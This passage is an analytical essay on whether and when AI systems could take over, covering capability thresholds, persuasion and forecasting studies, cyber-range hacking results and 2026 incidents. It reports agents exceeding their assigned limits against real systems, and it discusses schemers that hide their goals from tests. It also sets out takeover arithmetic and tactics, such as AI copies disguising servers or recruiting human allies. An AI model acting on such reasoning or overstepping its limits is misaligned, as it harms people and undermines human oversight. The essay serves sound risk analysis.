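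Grace also doubts that intelligence generally beats other advantages, such as money, allies and legal rights. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But earnings are a poor guide to what would happen in a conflict, because laws stop the cleverer people from taking what the others own.

### Does a small edge add up?

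In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied the point about chaos to strategy, arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term planning because the world is so unpredictable. On their view, an AI system with long-term goals would have little advantage over human leaders who use AI for short-term tasks. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, rejects the general argument that diminishing returns will keep AI weak, partly because a small advantage in ability can make a large difference to the result of a competition.

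Both positions can be right, depending on how many contests there are. The table gives the chance of winning most of a series of independent contests.

| Chance of winning each contest | 1 contest | 11 contests | 101 contests | 1,001 contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A trading firm or an election campaign may face thousands of small contests, so with a 55% chance of winning each, it is almost certain to win more than it loses. A single attempt to seize power would still have only a 55% chance of success. Having many contests doesn't help an AI system if one event, such as a government's decision to ban it, would settle them all.

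A small edge is worth even less in a plan that needs every step to succeed. If each of ten steps has a 55% chance of success, all ten succeed about once in 400 attempts, compared with about once in 1,000 if each has a 50% chance. Opponents can also learn between contests. Grace imagines much better advertisements, which people soon become much better at resisting.

### Can skill make up for fewer resources?

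Chess players can test this by having the stronger side start with a piece missing. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo 5–1 when it began each game without a knight. With equal pieces he would have had almost no chance. More recently, versions of the engine Leela trained to play from such positions have beaten grandmasters in fast games while a knight down.

An ordinary chess engine evaluates its moves against strong replies, so when it is a knight down it may rate them all as losing and give little preference to confusing ones. An engine designed to exploit human mistakes can keep the position complicated and wait for them. Its opponent should exchange pieces whenever possible, because the extra knight matters more when fewer pieces remain. At the extreme, an engine with only a king left can't win, and a beginner who has learned the method can checkmate it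 with a king and queen.

Skill can make up for a shortage of resources as long as the less skilled player still has difficult decisions to make. If a system runs in only one building, an operator who can cut the power there can win easily. But a regulator who must decide within an hour whether some strange trades are an attack faces a difficult decision that even an army would not help her make.

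In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a moderate advantage in technology and experience can let a small group gain control of a much larger population. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean with a small Portuguese fleet. By the same reasoning, an AI system might not need to be far ahead of humanity to take control.

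Critics answer that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Cortés, smallpox struck the Aztec capital before the final siege, and the Incas had just been through a civil war. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But he controlled ports and shipping rather than the vast populations inland. Famous conquests are also a biased sample, because they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. In 1528 he marched inland from the Florida coast with about 300 men, of whom only four are known to have survived.

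These criticisms weaken the claim that a small technological lead is enough, but Cortés's allies also show why "humanity" is often the wrong comparison. He never faced all the peoples of Mexico at once, because many of them hated the Aztecs more than they feared him. An AI system that could win over one government or faction wouldn't have to be stronger than everyone combined. How well it could do this would depend partly on how persuasive it was.

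### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think humans are already close to the limit in both areas.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed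 for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They didn't improve reliably, and they finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

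The AI's advantage seems to have come from how fast it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups that made more claims also changed minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Human slowness seems to matter a great deal in typed conversation, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that it doesn't matter in most areas.

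In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Most of the effects in the study faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months.

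These results refute the idea that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion by text, but not the prediction, which concerned actions against people's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity anyway. The experiments also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in text, so they couldn't get an AI to write their replies. A canvasser with AI help might have done as well as the AI alone.

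### Forecasting

AI forecasters have improved quickly, but on the forecasting platform Metaculus they trailed a group of selected human professionals in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the gap in scores grew from about 11 points to 20 (*AI forecasting in 2026*). Metaculus (2026) reported in February that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

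By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a test called ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the top system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. It plans to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

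In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters for paying clients, disputes the comparison. It says the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

The company also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. By contrast, Good Judgment says its forecasters gave a 100% chance to an American interest-rate cut in September 2025, when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one success can't show that 100% was the better forecast.

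In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. Copying the price would therefore have been a good strategy for nearly everyone, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

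Results from live competition are harder to explain by copying alone. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, with humans third and fourth. A developer at one AI forecasting firm had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. Luck probably played a part, since this was the sixth-best return in the market's history and a similar developer who lost his $35 would have gone unreported. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the same firm compares tournament wins to exhibition matches, but he has dropped his earlier view that AI can't compete with the best humans.

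Nobody has yet shown that AI clearly outperforms good human teams at forecasting, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not been refuted. But AI systems might not need to be more accurate to have an advantage. One forecaster says AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Someone who needs 10,000 forecasts by tomorrow can get them only from AI, even if a human team would do each one just as well.

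Choosing a strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. In tests about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters. They are working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

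## At what level of capability do the arguments begin to apply?

AI systems already out-persuade expert debaters by text, but nobody has shown that they clearly beat good teams of human forecasters. Whether such uneven systems are capable enough to be dangerous depends on the danger, and writers on AI risk have proposed different thresholds for different dangers. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and Bostrom each defined one, and Sotala (2018) added one lower than Bostrom's in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that enough systems with only human-level ability could overpower everyone.

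| Threshold | What it requires | What it is a threshold for | Does it depend on human defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness and planning across domains (Yudkowsky) | Knowing that people can switch the system off and that this would hurt its goals; choosing actions by their consequences in any field | Having a reason to resist shutdown | No |
| Advanced, planning, strategically aware systems (Carlsmith) | Similar awareness and planning, plus beating the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Power-seeking worth taking seriously | Partly |
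| Human-level systems in huge numbers (Karnofsky) | Doing any job that a person could do from a computer, in hundreds of millions of copies | Defeating humanity, if the copies unite against it | Yes |
| Major strategic advantage (Sotala) | Enough technology or other advantages to threaten ten million deaths or more | Global catastrophe | Yes |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Enough technology or other advantages to dominate the world completely | Takeover | Yes |

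A system can meet one of these thresholds without meeting the others. For example, it might have strong reasons to resist shutdown but be unable to, or it might be able to cause a catastrophe without knowing that it can be shut down.

### A reason to resist shutdown

Yudkowsky's threshold combines what Arbital calls big-picture strategic awareness and cross-domain consequentialism. A system with strategic awareness knows, for example, that it runs on a computer and will stop running if someone turns the computer off. Cross-domain consequentialism means working backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, even when those actions belong to different fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can look at the other's work and see how to strengthen a dam with honeycomb.

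Arbital suggests that a system may roughly grasp the big picture before it has the practical knowledge to act on it. For example, it might understand that its programmers can change its goals but know nothing about internet security. It would then have a reason to resist them, but would fail if it tried.

Carlsmith's more concrete test of strategic awareness is whether a system can predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it uses those predictions when it plans. Today's language models can write a sensible essay on either question, so the doubt is whether they use such predictions to plan. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses what to write in order to further some objective. AlphaGo, by contrast, plans well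 but can predict only what happens on a Go board.

Carlsmith also requires a system to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition. He intends it as roughly necessary for the risk he describes, not sufficient, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both. Some systems that meet all his conditions may therefore be harmless. A system that is good only at designing viruses, for example, wouldn't meet them but could still be dangerous if a person who wants power did the planning. His argument doesn't cover that danger, because it comes from the person's goals.

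### How much power is enough?

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage, for example by destroying civilization and being destroyed in the process. It wouldn't need superhuman ability either. Sotala points out that anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Whether a system has a major strategic advantage therefore depends on both its intelligence and what people let it control.

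Sotala calls abilities that could do damage on this scale "crucial capabilities", and he discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. A system might be dangerously good at one of them and poor at nearly everything else. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he writes that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

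Sotala argues that competition between AI systems could lead a hostile system to act long before it was almost sure to win. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of taking over if it acts now. In a year its chance would be 50%, but a rival is 95% likely to act first and shut it out. Waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance (0.05 × 0.5), so it does better to act now. A weak system might therefore attempt a takeover that will almost certainly fail, and kill many people in the attempt. The example assumes that the system cares about little besides taking over. A system that was fairly content to keep working for people would have much less reason to take that risk.

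Karnofsky's argument relies on numbers. The computing power that trained a system can afterwards run copies of it, and

copies running for a year = computing power used in training / computing power that one copy uses in a year

He takes his estimates of both quantities from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. Its developer could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, so their number might grow quickly.

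One objection is that people could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that the copies could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Another objection is that some AI systems would defend people against the rest. He replies that a balance of power won't help if AI systems coordinate with each other against humans, but whether they would is the main point in dispute, and he deliberately sets aside why they might. His argument depends little on how intelligent each copy is but heavily on their unity, because systems working for different companies and governments would have to share a hostile aim.

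### One long plan or many attempts

An unreliable system can still pass a threshold if one success is enough. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). As with small advantages, the odds are much worse when every step of a plan has to succeed.

| Chance of success each time | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in a row |
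|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A takeover that must stay secret until it is complete needs something like ten successes in a row.

Repeated attempts help much less if failures attract attention. Suppose the system with the 10% success rate can try ten times, but each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people who then stop it for good. Its chance of succeeding at least once drops from 65% to 18%.

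The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. If the results were independent, an attacker who made ten such requests would have a 59% chance of getting help at least once. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, which makes repeated attempts harder.

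### How long a task can AI systems finish?

The best-known measure of whether AI systems can carry out long plans comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this figure rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

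The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to find where the model starts to fail. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

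A 50% success rate is a low standard for a long plan, since a model that completes a 12-hour task half the time would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task, mistakes are penalized in few of them, and none involves cooperating or competing with other agents. The lack of opponents matters most for arguments about AI risk, because a system that resists shutdown has to outdo people who are trying to stop it.

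In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons on real research. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, current systems are further from Karnofsky's threshold than the chart suggests, because a human-level remote worker has to handle unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds.

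### Breaking into a protected network

Current systems come closer to some thresholds in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into. The table combines results from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
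|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-protected company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

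The Last Ones has 32 steps. If every step had to work first time, a success rate of 30% would mean that each step worked about 96.3% of the time, and a rate of 60% would mean 98.4%. A small gain in reliability can therefore double a system's success at a long task. (A real agent can retry a step, so it needs less reliability than this.)

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy cyber range, which contains no deliberately planted way in. The models started without passwords and had to gain control of the fictional company's research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold out for much longer, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's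 toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

AISI's researchers said the results support classifying both models as meeting OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, where OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra. A model at that level can develop and carry out new attacks on protected targets by itself. The label doesn't indicate whether the model would do so unasked.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but nobody watching it. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Even twelve successes in twelve attempts leave some doubt about reliability, because a system that succeeded only 78% of the time would get the same result about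 one time in twenty.

Still, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But it notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

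GPT-6 Astra had a more mixed record in outside tests on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top category, "elite". It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so its strengths don't fully match people's idea of difficulty.

Its other abilities are uneven too. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but the combination is plausible. Such a model could pass a threshold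 for breaking into networks and still be much too clumsy to manipulate people for months without their noticing.

### How defences move the threshold

Thresholds that depend on winning a conflict rise when defences improve. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the level of skill that would threaten the world depends on how well the world can defend itself. Yudkowsky's threshold for shutdown doesn't change, because better defences don't make it harder for a system to learn that it has an off switch.

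Zero Energy shows how this could work in hacking. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. Suppose a security team took 24 hours to find and shut out an intruder, and the models worked at the same pace with the team present. The team would stop most of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would finish first. A team that took 12 hours would stop most of either model's successful runs.

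The NCSC therefore advises companies to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders and practise isolating infected systems. Models that anyone can download trail the best ones by about four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Companies will then face many more attackers with such tools, and the tools' developers won't be able to refuse the attackers' requests.

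Faster AI progress gives defenders less time. Anthropic has set its threshold for this at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It said in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached that point. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

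METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the contributions are additive, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.8, just below Anthropic's threshold. But METR's range for the total runs from 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be above or below it. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public report.

### What the 2026 incidents show

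In 2026, AI agents in several organizations' tests took actions that their operators hadn't intended, including some against real systems outside the tests. In AISI's tests, the agents had internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, they went beyond their task and used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

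The incidents are strong evidence that an agent far from ideal can do harm outside its assigned limits. It needs some skill, enough persistence to keep looking for a way to finish the task, and access that people have given it. Even if only one run in a hundred goes wrong, an organization that carries out 500 independent runs has a 99% chance of at least one incident.

The incidents don't show that the agents had goals that outlasted their tasks. An agent that goes too far while trying to finish its assignment may have misunderstood the limits, or training may have taught it to keep trying when it should give up. Researchers would have better evidence of a lasting goal if a model pursued the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks, or kept pursuing it after its task was over.

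More capable models don't always overstep more often. After one of the incidents, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test by the company that sells the model. Zvi reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra commonly expands its tasks beyond what users asked for.

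The incidents were not close to a takeover either. Carlsmith counts unintended power-seeking as high-impact when it causes more than $1 trillion of damage in total, and these incidents caused far less. They also provide little evidence about whether some model is hiding a long-term goal. A careful schemer would avoid conspicuous break-ins during a test, so the agents that broke in probably weren't careful schemers. But a model that behaved well in the same tests might be either safe or a careful schemer.
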